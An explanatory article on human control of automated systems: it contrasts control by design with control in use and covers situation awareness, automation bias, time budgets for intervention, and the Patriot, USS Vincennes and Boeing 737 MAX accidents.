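# Human control designed into AI systems and human control exercised during use

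## Control by design, control in use, and what an operator needs to intervene

Human control of an automated system is the ability of people to understand what the system is doing and to change or stop it when they need to. These systems range from factory lines and autopilots to air-defence weapons, self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps, such as by running commands or sending messages. Engineers provide some of this control by building displays, alarms, limits and stop controls into a system before anyone uses it. The people who run the system provide the rest through procedures, staffing, training and the decisions they make while it operates. Researchers have studied how control by design and control in use fit together since the early days of radar and process control, so much of what they know concerns machines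 that don't use machine learning.

A department store escalator, for example, has a stop button at each end, and a mechanic checks every month that both work. One afternoon a child's shoe catches at the edge of a step. The attendant responsible for pressing the button is three metres away with her back to the escalator. She would press it at once if she knew about the shoe, but it takes her eight seconds to turn round, and until then nobody in the store who could stop the escalator knows that they need to.

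### iPRAW's grid

The names for the two kinds of control come from arms control. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) advised the government experts who discuss such weapons at the United Nations. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) describes an independent group with backgrounds in engineering, law, ethics, political science and military analysis, which had its money from the German Federal Foreign Office and was to run from March 2017 to June 2022. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

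On 9 April 2018 Marcel Dickow, of the Berlin institute that organised the panel, presented its scheme in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's report of the event, *The human role in LAWS* (2018), he used "control by design" for technical features that enable human control, such as the interface, and "control in use" for procedures that do so. To keep control, the operator (the person who runs or supervises the system) needed situational understanding, which meant knowing the surroundings and the state of the machine. The operator also needed to be able to intervene and take back control at any time.

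Crossing the two pairs gives four cells, and a chemical plant can fill all of them.

| | Situational understanding | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | A screen that shows the target temperature beside the measured one | A shutdown switch with its own wiring, which works even when the control software has crashed |
| **Control in use** | A handover in which the next shift watches the plant for a quarter of an hour before taking over | A standing rule that any operator may shut down without asking, and regular drills in doing it |

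The escalator's problem is in the lower left cell. The mechanic's monthly check covers the upper right cell, and the store can't use it to find out where the attendant is looking.

iPRAW's wording shifted over the years. In iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) control by design "restricts" a weapon's capabilities through deliberate choices, especially in how the weapon selects and attacks targets, while control in use means procedures during the attack. An interface gives the operator something, whereas a restriction takes something away from the machine, and the two can partly stand in for each other: a crew can manage with a poorer display if the weapon is physically unable to fire outside a narrow sector. Both versions belong in the top row. The 2020 paper is also blunt about how far the top row reaches. Whoever sells a weapon with autonomous functions cannot guarantee, at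 the point of sale, how much control the buyer's people will exercise. The rows of the grid therefore often belong to different organisations, sometimes in different countries. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, welcomed the distinction in a statement of March 2019, in which ICRAC placed ultimate responsibility for the use of force in the specific context of its use, which is to say in the bottom row.

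Outside the weapons debate, Liu and Xu (2025) also argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people must be able to understand any AI system and intervene in it. They add that people must be able to trace responsibility for the outcome afterwards.

### Two weapons with the same autonomy

In a statement to the government experts, iPRAW described two hypothetical weapons that select and fire on targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other also counterattacks the place they came from. The panel thought that good design and continued supervision after activation could amount to meaningful human control of the interceptor. It thought the counterattack also required an understanding of the specific situation at the source of the fire and a legal judgement before any force was used.

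Filling in the grid for each weapon shows why they differ. The interceptor's crew can find out most of what matters before they switch it on: what sort of object flies like a mortar round, which friendly aircraft are due, and where the debris will fall. Once a round is in the air, they have only seconds, which is too little time to approve each shot, so control has to come mainly from limits built into the weapon. The crew monitors the whole system and stays ready to stop it. With the counterattacking weapon, the important facts concern a place several kilometres away, and they change. Civilians may have walked into the area. The soldiers who fired may have surrendered or be lying wounded, in which case the law protects them. A radar that tracks a shell back to its origin detects none of this. There is usually less hurry, since the shell has already landed or been shot down, so there may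 be time for somebody to look at the place first.

The two imagined weapons need different control because they do different things, which is close to iPRAW's point. Yet both meet the definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The report cites a count of 49 existing systems that meet this definition, most of them closer to the interceptor. They follow simple rules, protect ships and bases from projectiles, and nearly always have a human supervisor who can switch them off. Deciding whether to call such a system "automated" or "autonomous" would not help a commander work out how to supervise it. The difference between the two weapons has become more pressing since 2019. ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards looser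 constraints on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and what they use them against.

In the same statement, iPRAW says the interface must let the operator see why the system produced a particular outcome, though nobody has to understand the software line by line. It also says that when something fails, the interface must make clear what the operator now needs to do, give them enough time and information to work that out, and halt the use of force immediately. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise describes the interface as the means by which operators maintain awareness and can deactivate or override a weapon.

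Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) point out in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* that too much sensor data can unsettle decision-makers and slow them down, which is why modern systems merge and filter it first. The filter then determines what the commander sees. If no human controls the filter, they doubt that the commander has much control, even when the commander can operate the switch.

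### What the operator has to know, and how automation takes it away

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, situational understanding is called situation awareness. The usual account is Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), which divides it into three levels. At the first level, perception, a person takes in the relevant facts, such as that the pressure in a tank reads eight bar and read six a minute ago. At the second, comprehension, the person realises that the inlet valve has stuck open. At the third, projection, the person predicts that at this rate the tank will burst in about four minutes.

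People can fail at any one of these levels even when they have succeeded at the level below. An operator may read every gauge correctly but not know what has broken, or know what has broken but misjudge how much time is left. The third level, projection, matters most for intervention, because an operator needs it to know when to press the button. It is also the hardest to put on a display. A gauge more or less provides the first level by itself, but comprehension and projection depend on what the operator knows about how the plant behaves.

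People who watch automation instead of doing the task tend to lose that knowledge and their readiness to act, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in a 1995 experiment on a navigation task, in which an expert system either advised people or chose for them, then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. People who only receive an answer do not work through the situation as they must to produce one.

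*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why engineers keep putting people in this position. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they think of the operator as unreliable and inefficient, but then leave that same operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

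An operator needs skill to take over, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again and struggle to tell whether the plant is swinging because of a fault or because of his own corrections. He has to take over when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation, because the former manual operators who monitored the automated plants of her time relied on skills their successors would never get the chance to acquire.

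Operators also lose their knowledge of the current state of the process. Manual operators, she noted, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm has not had that time and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may require a written log to keep people attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, since a controller that compensates for a leak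 holds all the readings steady until it can compensate no further. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it follows its rules, and no display can fully solve this problem. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, but the company bought the computer because it did not trust human judgement on that point.

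Her remedies come from both rows of the grid. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, if that suggestion is "laughable", practise on a simulator. Computers that need human checking should work by methods and at a speed a person can follow, even if that makes them less efficient. Adding a human check is not enough by itself. She cites a 1980 study in which the computer's help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to do the checking as well. Plants that rarely need human intervention may need to spend the most on operator training.

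Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and some of her evidence is anecdotal. At one plant, for example, operators switched everything to manual on the night shift unless a manager was present, perhaps to stay in practice or because they were bored. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, and many real control rooms are busier than that. She acknowledges that a plant with frequent alarms gives its operators plenty of practice.

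Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies this point to her whole profession. It argues that human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variation in what people do, but that few of these measures would work if people didn't vary what they do to make up for the gaps. If that is right, a company that fills all four cells with rules and devices can still end up with less control, because it has removed the improvisation that the rules depended on.

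An operator who is alert and has the relevant facts can still fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A familiar example is a driver who turns into a river because the navigation system shows a road there, and experiments have measured the bias in doctors. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as novices. The bias is a problem for any scheme that relies on understanding and intervention, since an operator can have both the information and the means to intervene and still follow the machine. The ICRC gives it as one reason why human supervision is no panacea, along with poor awareness and a "moral buffer", the sense that the machine rather than the person is answerable for what happens.

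### Whether there is time

The same report lists three requirements for effective supervision: situational awareness, a mechanism for intervening, and enough time. The grid includes awareness and mechanism but not time, and many well-designed arrangements fail because operators have too little of it.

Call the period between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which intervention can still prevent harm the time budget. An intervention succeeds only if

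time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + the system's response time ≤ time budget.

In a hypothetical example, a chemical reactor's cooling begins to fail, and the reaction will run away 120 seconds after the first change in the data. The operator needs 15 seconds to notice the problem, 40 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to throw the switch. The emergency cooling then takes 30 seconds to work. The total is 100 seconds, which leaves a margin of 20.

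Now the company adds an automatic controller that opens the coolant valve a little wider whenever the temperature rises, so the temperature on the screen stays flat. The operator sees nothing odd until 60 seconds in, when the valve is fully open and the reading jumps. With the other four terms unchanged, the total is 145 seconds, and the intervention comes 25 seconds too late. The controller worked as designed, the emergency cooling worked, and the operator was no slower than before.

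Suppose the company responds with drills that halve the time for understanding from 40 seconds to 20. The total falls to 125 seconds, still five seconds too late. If the engineers instead make the screen show the valve's position and sound a tone when it opens unusually far, noticing might take 25 seconds, for a total of 110. With both measures, the total is 90. In this plant, control in use could not by itself make up for a design choice, though with other numbers the reverse might have been true.

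A single number makes the arrangement look better than it is, because crews differ. If the median is 110 seconds and one crew in five needs more than 120, the company loses the reactor in one out of five such failures, even though its typical crew acts in time. The terms also depend on each other. An operator in a hurry can spend less time understanding the failure, which keeps the total within the time available but may lead to the wrong intervention.

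Bainbridge argued that how much to rely on people to intervene depends on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can wait several minutes while operators diagnose the problem, they can shut it down manually. For somewhat faster failures, responses that operators have practised until they are automatic can give them more time. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

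Guidance from the University of York calls the automatic version an "automated off switch". Stock exchanges use one to suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Such a switch makes the whole intervention a matter of control by design, so people have to check beforehand that it will detect the right conditions. It is also suitable only where turning the system off is safe. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, which a stop button cannot do.

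### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the better and more complete the automation, the worse people should do when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They sorted the experimental conditions by degree of automation. In their scheme, a machine can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within one stage, for instance by offering a single recommendation instead of a list.

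As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though the workload pattern was weaker. Performance when the automation failed got worse, and situation awareness declined. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. These declines seemed most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action, which fits Endsley and Kiris's earlier findings. A person given a good analysis must still think about the situation to choose an action, but can skip that thinking if the machine makes the choice.

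In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off that the meta-analysis predicts. They concluded that the laboratory pattern may not carry over to complex work, and that designers should be wary of relying on it.

Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and colleagues, from the other camp, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They objected to the kind of automation in the simulator, the way the study assessed situation awareness and the lack of any measure of routine performance, without which it is hard to show a trade-off. They also suspected that the study had too little statistical power, and noted that the operators' own ratings did point towards the effect.

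In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides who gets how much automation and when it fails, so a difference between the groups has a clear cause, and a result from 18 such experiments is unlikely to be due to chance. But participants have usually learned a simplified task shortly beforehand, and the meta-analysis summarised results by their statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a real control room. A simulator study with licensed crews uses real displays and procedures and people with years of training, but it has few crews, because few exist and their time is expensive. With so few, ordinary differences between crews can hide an effect large enough to worry a regulator, so a study that finds no trade-off has not yet shown that there is none.

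Both results could well be true. Experienced crews talk to each other, know the plant from other angles and notice when something seems wrong, and *The ironies of human factors* gives reason to expect that they fill gaps that trip up a novice alone at a screen. The paper does not settle the disagreement, but it suggests that a better test should vary how much room the crew has to adapt. In the meantime, the meta-analysis seems the safer guide for a designer, because wrongly following it leads to some unnecessary training and a little lost efficiency, while wrongly ignoring it leads to discovering the mistake during an emergency.

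Neither kind of study measures the slowest problem Bainbridge describes, the loss of skill over years in which nothing goes wrong. Crews in a simulator study expect something to break that day, but hardly anyone expects that on a quiet night shift.

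## Air defence crews: the Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commanding general at Fort Bliss, the site of the US Army's air defence school, asked how to make a crew vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot air-defence system since the late 1970s. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots had shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that he was not surprised.

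In 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner using a system that left the decision to them. Engineers had written the rules for both weapons by hand, without machine learning.

### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. The radar detects and tracks an object. Software compares the object's flight path with stored criteria for different threats, and an interrogator sends the object a coded radio signal. A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that replies with the right code. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Missiles don't reply, so the lack of a reply counts towards a hostile classification. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

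In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) put the time for a veto at a few seconds.

Hawley criticises automatic mode as nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. The contractor had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting ballistic missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriots work at lower altitudes, among friendly traffic, where there are many more chances to misidentify something. The Army fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

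Crews used the Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because the steps of intercepting a ballistic missile happen too fast for a person to manage each one. According to official figures, Patriots destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those it fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9 per cent. According to Hawley, the Army still came home with great confidence in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly hit friendly aircraft.

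### A Tornado over Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The symbol on the screen showed such a missile coming directly at the battery. The interrogator got no IFF (identification friend or foe) reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

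The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying without a working IFF but no way of knowing they needed it. The battery could check an encrypted code, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though the Tornado might not have answered Mode 1 either if its IFF had lost power.

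The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of which aircraft were in the sky. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But if a real anti-radiation missile is approaching, a crew that waits loses its radar, and the Army had trained this crew to engage early.

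It's not entirely clear what mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account suggests that batteries were already in automatic mode. In either case, the crew had a minute to prevent the shot, and nothing on the screen gave them a reason to.

### An F/A-18 and a false missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

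On 2 April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came to ready.

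The newest Patriot interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In this case, it found no ballistic missile and picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. He gives no figure for how much time they had.

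The standby rule was a clear example of human control exercised during use. Commanders added a human step after a fatal accident, and a person carried it out. The rule failed because he either didn't know or didn't remember what the battery would do next, which is a failure of projection in Endsley's terms. An Army board later recommended that he receive a formal reprimand because he had enough evidence to abort the missile and didn't. Hawley calls this hindsight and believes the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

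### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's whole performance in the war. Its review included a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The causes that the two inquiries named fall into the following groups.

| Cause | Named by | Design or use |
|---|---|---|
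| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq | Ministry of Defence | Design |
| The Tornado's IFF could fail without a cockpit warning | Ministry of Defence | Design, of the aircraft |
| Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly | Defense Science Board | Design |
| Patriots, radar aircraft and ships could not reliably share and match their tracks | Defense Science Board | Design |
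| The largely automatic protocol, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, which this war did not bring | Defense Science Board | Design |
| The Army trained crews to trust the system | Both | Use |
| The battery worked alone, without its communications equipment | Ministry of Defence | Use |
| Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes | Ministry of Defence | Use |
| The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing on a misclassified aircraft | Ministry of Defence | Use |
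| Planners routed aircraft without regard to Patriot positions, and gave aircrew misleading instructions on flying without IFF | Ministry of Defence | Use |

Some of these could count as either design or use. Engineers programmed the broad criteria, but somebody could have narrowed them for Iraq before the war. The confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles is even harder to classify. Ding cites evidence that testers had found this problem before the war, that nobody had corrected it, and that crew training did not mention it. A developer who leaves a known fault in a weapon is relying on its users to catch it.

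The Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's failures, familiar from many exercises, had never been properly fixed. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Officials and contractors set the requirements first, and soldiers try the product only when it is nearly finished and changes have become expensive. This explanation fits the Patriot well but is harder to test in general. Ding studied three accidents and only one success, the flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, and the military presumably buys plenty of other software the same way without fatal accidents.

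The Board also gave figures that help to explain why crews trusted the system. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriots mistakenly shot at two friendly aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, which makes the system seem very reliable. Patriots also engaged nine ballistic missiles in that period, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs something like the second figure, because the operator must judge how likely the symbol is to be wrong. The 18 per cent excludes any false alarms that didn't end in a shot.

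### Crews trained to trust the system

Hawley's explanation starts well before the 2003 war. After 1991, he writes, the Army put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and trained them less. The training consisted largely of rote drills meant to certify people quickly for the crew rota. Crews learned to trust the system without question.

The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". This seems to contradict Hawley, but they are applying different standards. Although the crew had completed the Army's training, the board itself says that this training concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. A soldier could pass by carrying out the drill correctly, without ever having practised recognising a false alarm, as the crew needed to do that night. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in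 practice fully automated.

He is partly vouching for his own foresight. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about automatic mode, and he reports that a specialist on the later investigation told him it had predicted everything that happened. He claims less for his profession, which he thinks can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often. Both official inquiries supported his account of the training, finding that the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

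After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of the decision to fire, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. Crews may have improved since then.

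Hawley also came to doubt that training could solve the problem. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who must stay alert for hours and then understand an unfamiliar situation in a minute.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner but could not determine what type of aircraft it was, so the crew had to judge. They took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and radioed warnings, but got no answer, perhaps because the pilot wasn't listening on those channels. At 10.51, four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on the ship's radar, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. The ship's missiles killed all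 290 people on board.

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly. The aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. Ding gives several explanations for the mistake, all involving the display.

The simplest explanation is that the Vincennes's display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare successive readings in his head or on a scratch pad during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships off Vietnam, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that showed the rate of change. He recalled screaming at his boss about it. Some of the crew may also have mistaken the aircraft's shrinking distance for its altitude.

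Kristen Ann Dotterway's later reconstruction suggests another possibility, which Ding treats as plausible but unproven: the crew may have confused two aircraft because Aegis changed the airliner's track number. In her account, the Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate that shared data with the Vincennes, tracked it as 4131, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier elsewhere. No alert told the crew about the change, and when somebody on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the answer described the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

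The captain of the Sides had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane. This is good evidence that a crew could read the situation correctly, but it isn't a fair test of Aegis, because the Sides didn't have the system and the Vincennes was in a gunfight. Bode and Watts add that the Navy had loosened its rules on using force after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, so captains were under pressure to shoot early.

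The official investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed and treated stress as a significant factor. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the captain never received the clear evidence he needed. A memorandum with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved the findings and called for the withdrawal of an administrative censure. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. The Navy later redesigned parts of the Aegis interface after a seven-year research project, which suggests that the original design was flawed, even if the system had performed as designed.

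### A veto and a decision

Over Iraq on 2 April 2003, the Patriot crews held a veto, but the director whose order released the missile thought he was only preparing to fire, so he could hardly have stopped the shot. On the Vincennes, a person decided to fire, believing that an aircraft was diving towards him when it was climbing away from an airport. Semi-automatic mode would have required the Patriot crew to authorise the shot at the Tornado over Kuwait, but they would have had the same symbol on the display and the same lack of an IFF response.

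Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* ranks weapons by how much control they leave to people. He rejects weapons that attack unless somebody vetoes the attack within a short time, because the time pressure encourages people to believe the machine, and he gives the Patriot shootdowns as his example. He also rejects weapons for which a computer picks the target and a person approves it. In an experiment by Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators who worked this way were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

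Sharkey's top level requires a person to have full awareness of the target area and enough time to deliberate. The Vincennes shows how much that requirement matters. The ship ranks near the top of his scale if the only test is who took the decision, but its crew understood the aircraft no better than the Patriot operators understood theirs. The Vincennes crew also did better on the time-budget condition, with four minutes against about one minute for the crew that hit the Tornado.

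The two crews also made opposite errors, which makes it hard to give general advice about trust. The Patriot crews believed a system that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew acted on a wrong altitude even though their system had the right one. Some analysts call the Vincennes error "under-trust", meaning that a person disregards good information from a machine. Bode and Watts think the complexity of the interaction explains more, and the label seems unfair to people who may have thought they were reporting exactly what the machine showed. Telling crews to be more sceptical might have saved the Tornado, but it would have helped on the Vincennes only if someone had doubted the crew's own reports.

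### Has control become "meaningless"?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that human control of air defence has become "meaningless" in some situations. They mean that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate about a particular target, and that decades of handing tasks to machines have gradually lowered armed forces' standard for an acceptable human role. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, so a low standard there could spread to other weapons without anyone openly choosing it.

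They set three conditions for meaningful control, which they want to see in a treaty. First, operators must understand how the weapon selects its targets, including its known weaknesses. Second, they must understand the situation around them. Third, they must be able to scrutinise the machine's target selection instead of over-trusting it, and to call off the attack. iPRAW's requirements of understanding and intervention cover much of this, but the requirement to know the weapon's weaknesses is more specific. The Patriot crews plainly did not meet it, through no fault of their own.

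Another case that Bode and Watts examine shows how little time and information an operator may have. In January 2020 an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1, a short-range air defence system, shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the data and could not reach their superiors to ask for permission. They also appear to have lacked a good picture of the surrounding air traffic. An Iranian commander said they had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts could not establish whether the system was in manual or automatic mode, though they think the official account suggests it was in manual mode.

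The study is based on a catalogue of 28 systems and a close look at some notorious failures. The failures show that human control can exist in name only, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates the thousands of occasions on which a crew looked at a symbol and correctly did nothing. The claim that human control has declined over time has even weaker support. The catalogue shows that the systems have taken on more tasks, which is only indirect evidence about what crews do. The deadliest of these American cases, the Vincennes, came early, and a human decision was central to it.

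Supporters of automation usually reply that air defence needs it because missiles are fast and may arrive in large numbers. Hawley makes this argument too, despite his criticism of the Patriot. Operators facing a mass attack could be overwhelmed if they had to manage each shot, and those who trust the system too little could hold it back when it needs to fire. The Defense Science Board also thought a heavy missile attack would call for the automatic design. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused casualties or damage. Failing to fire can be worse than firing by mistake. In 1991 a timing error in the software stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud that struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

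This is a strong case for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but it doesn't answer Bode and Watts. When a machine has to act too quickly for its operator to judge the target, the speed that makes automation necessary also weakens the operator's control of that shot. Reserving automatic mode for ballistic missiles doesn't help much either, because the launcher that killed Lieutenant White was set that way. As with iPRAW's interceptor, most of the control has to come beforehand, here from narrower criteria and from keeping friendly aircraft out of the way. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, a repaired IFF, and a protocol that gave operators more control.

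After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed the Patriot from combat, and that by luck no more ballistic missiles came. When he wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request authorisation.

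## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function its pilots were not told about

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS is conventional automation without machine learning, but the accidents matter to the study of human control because investigators found an unusually complete record of what the designers assumed pilots would do.

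### What MCAS did

The MAX is a later version of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines in redesigned housings. Boeing found early on that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, Boeing added MCAS because regulations do not allow the pitch controls to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and because it wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

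MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle with switches on the control wheel, which drive an electric motor, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. They call this trimming. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It could act only when the pilots were flying without the autopilot and had fully retracted the flaps.
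2. It took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. The left and right flight control computers took turns, flight by flight, and each used the sensor on its own side.
3. When the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.
4. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it started again.

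The fifth step relied on pilots to trim the aircraft all the way back each time. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the aircraft is one degree further out of trim after every round. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, and KNKT estimated that two full activations without correction would reach that limit.

The first design had allowed 0.6 degrees, but Boeing raised the limit after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed. Pulling back on the column of a 737 normally interrupts any electric nose-down trim, but MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the interruption whenever MCAS was active.

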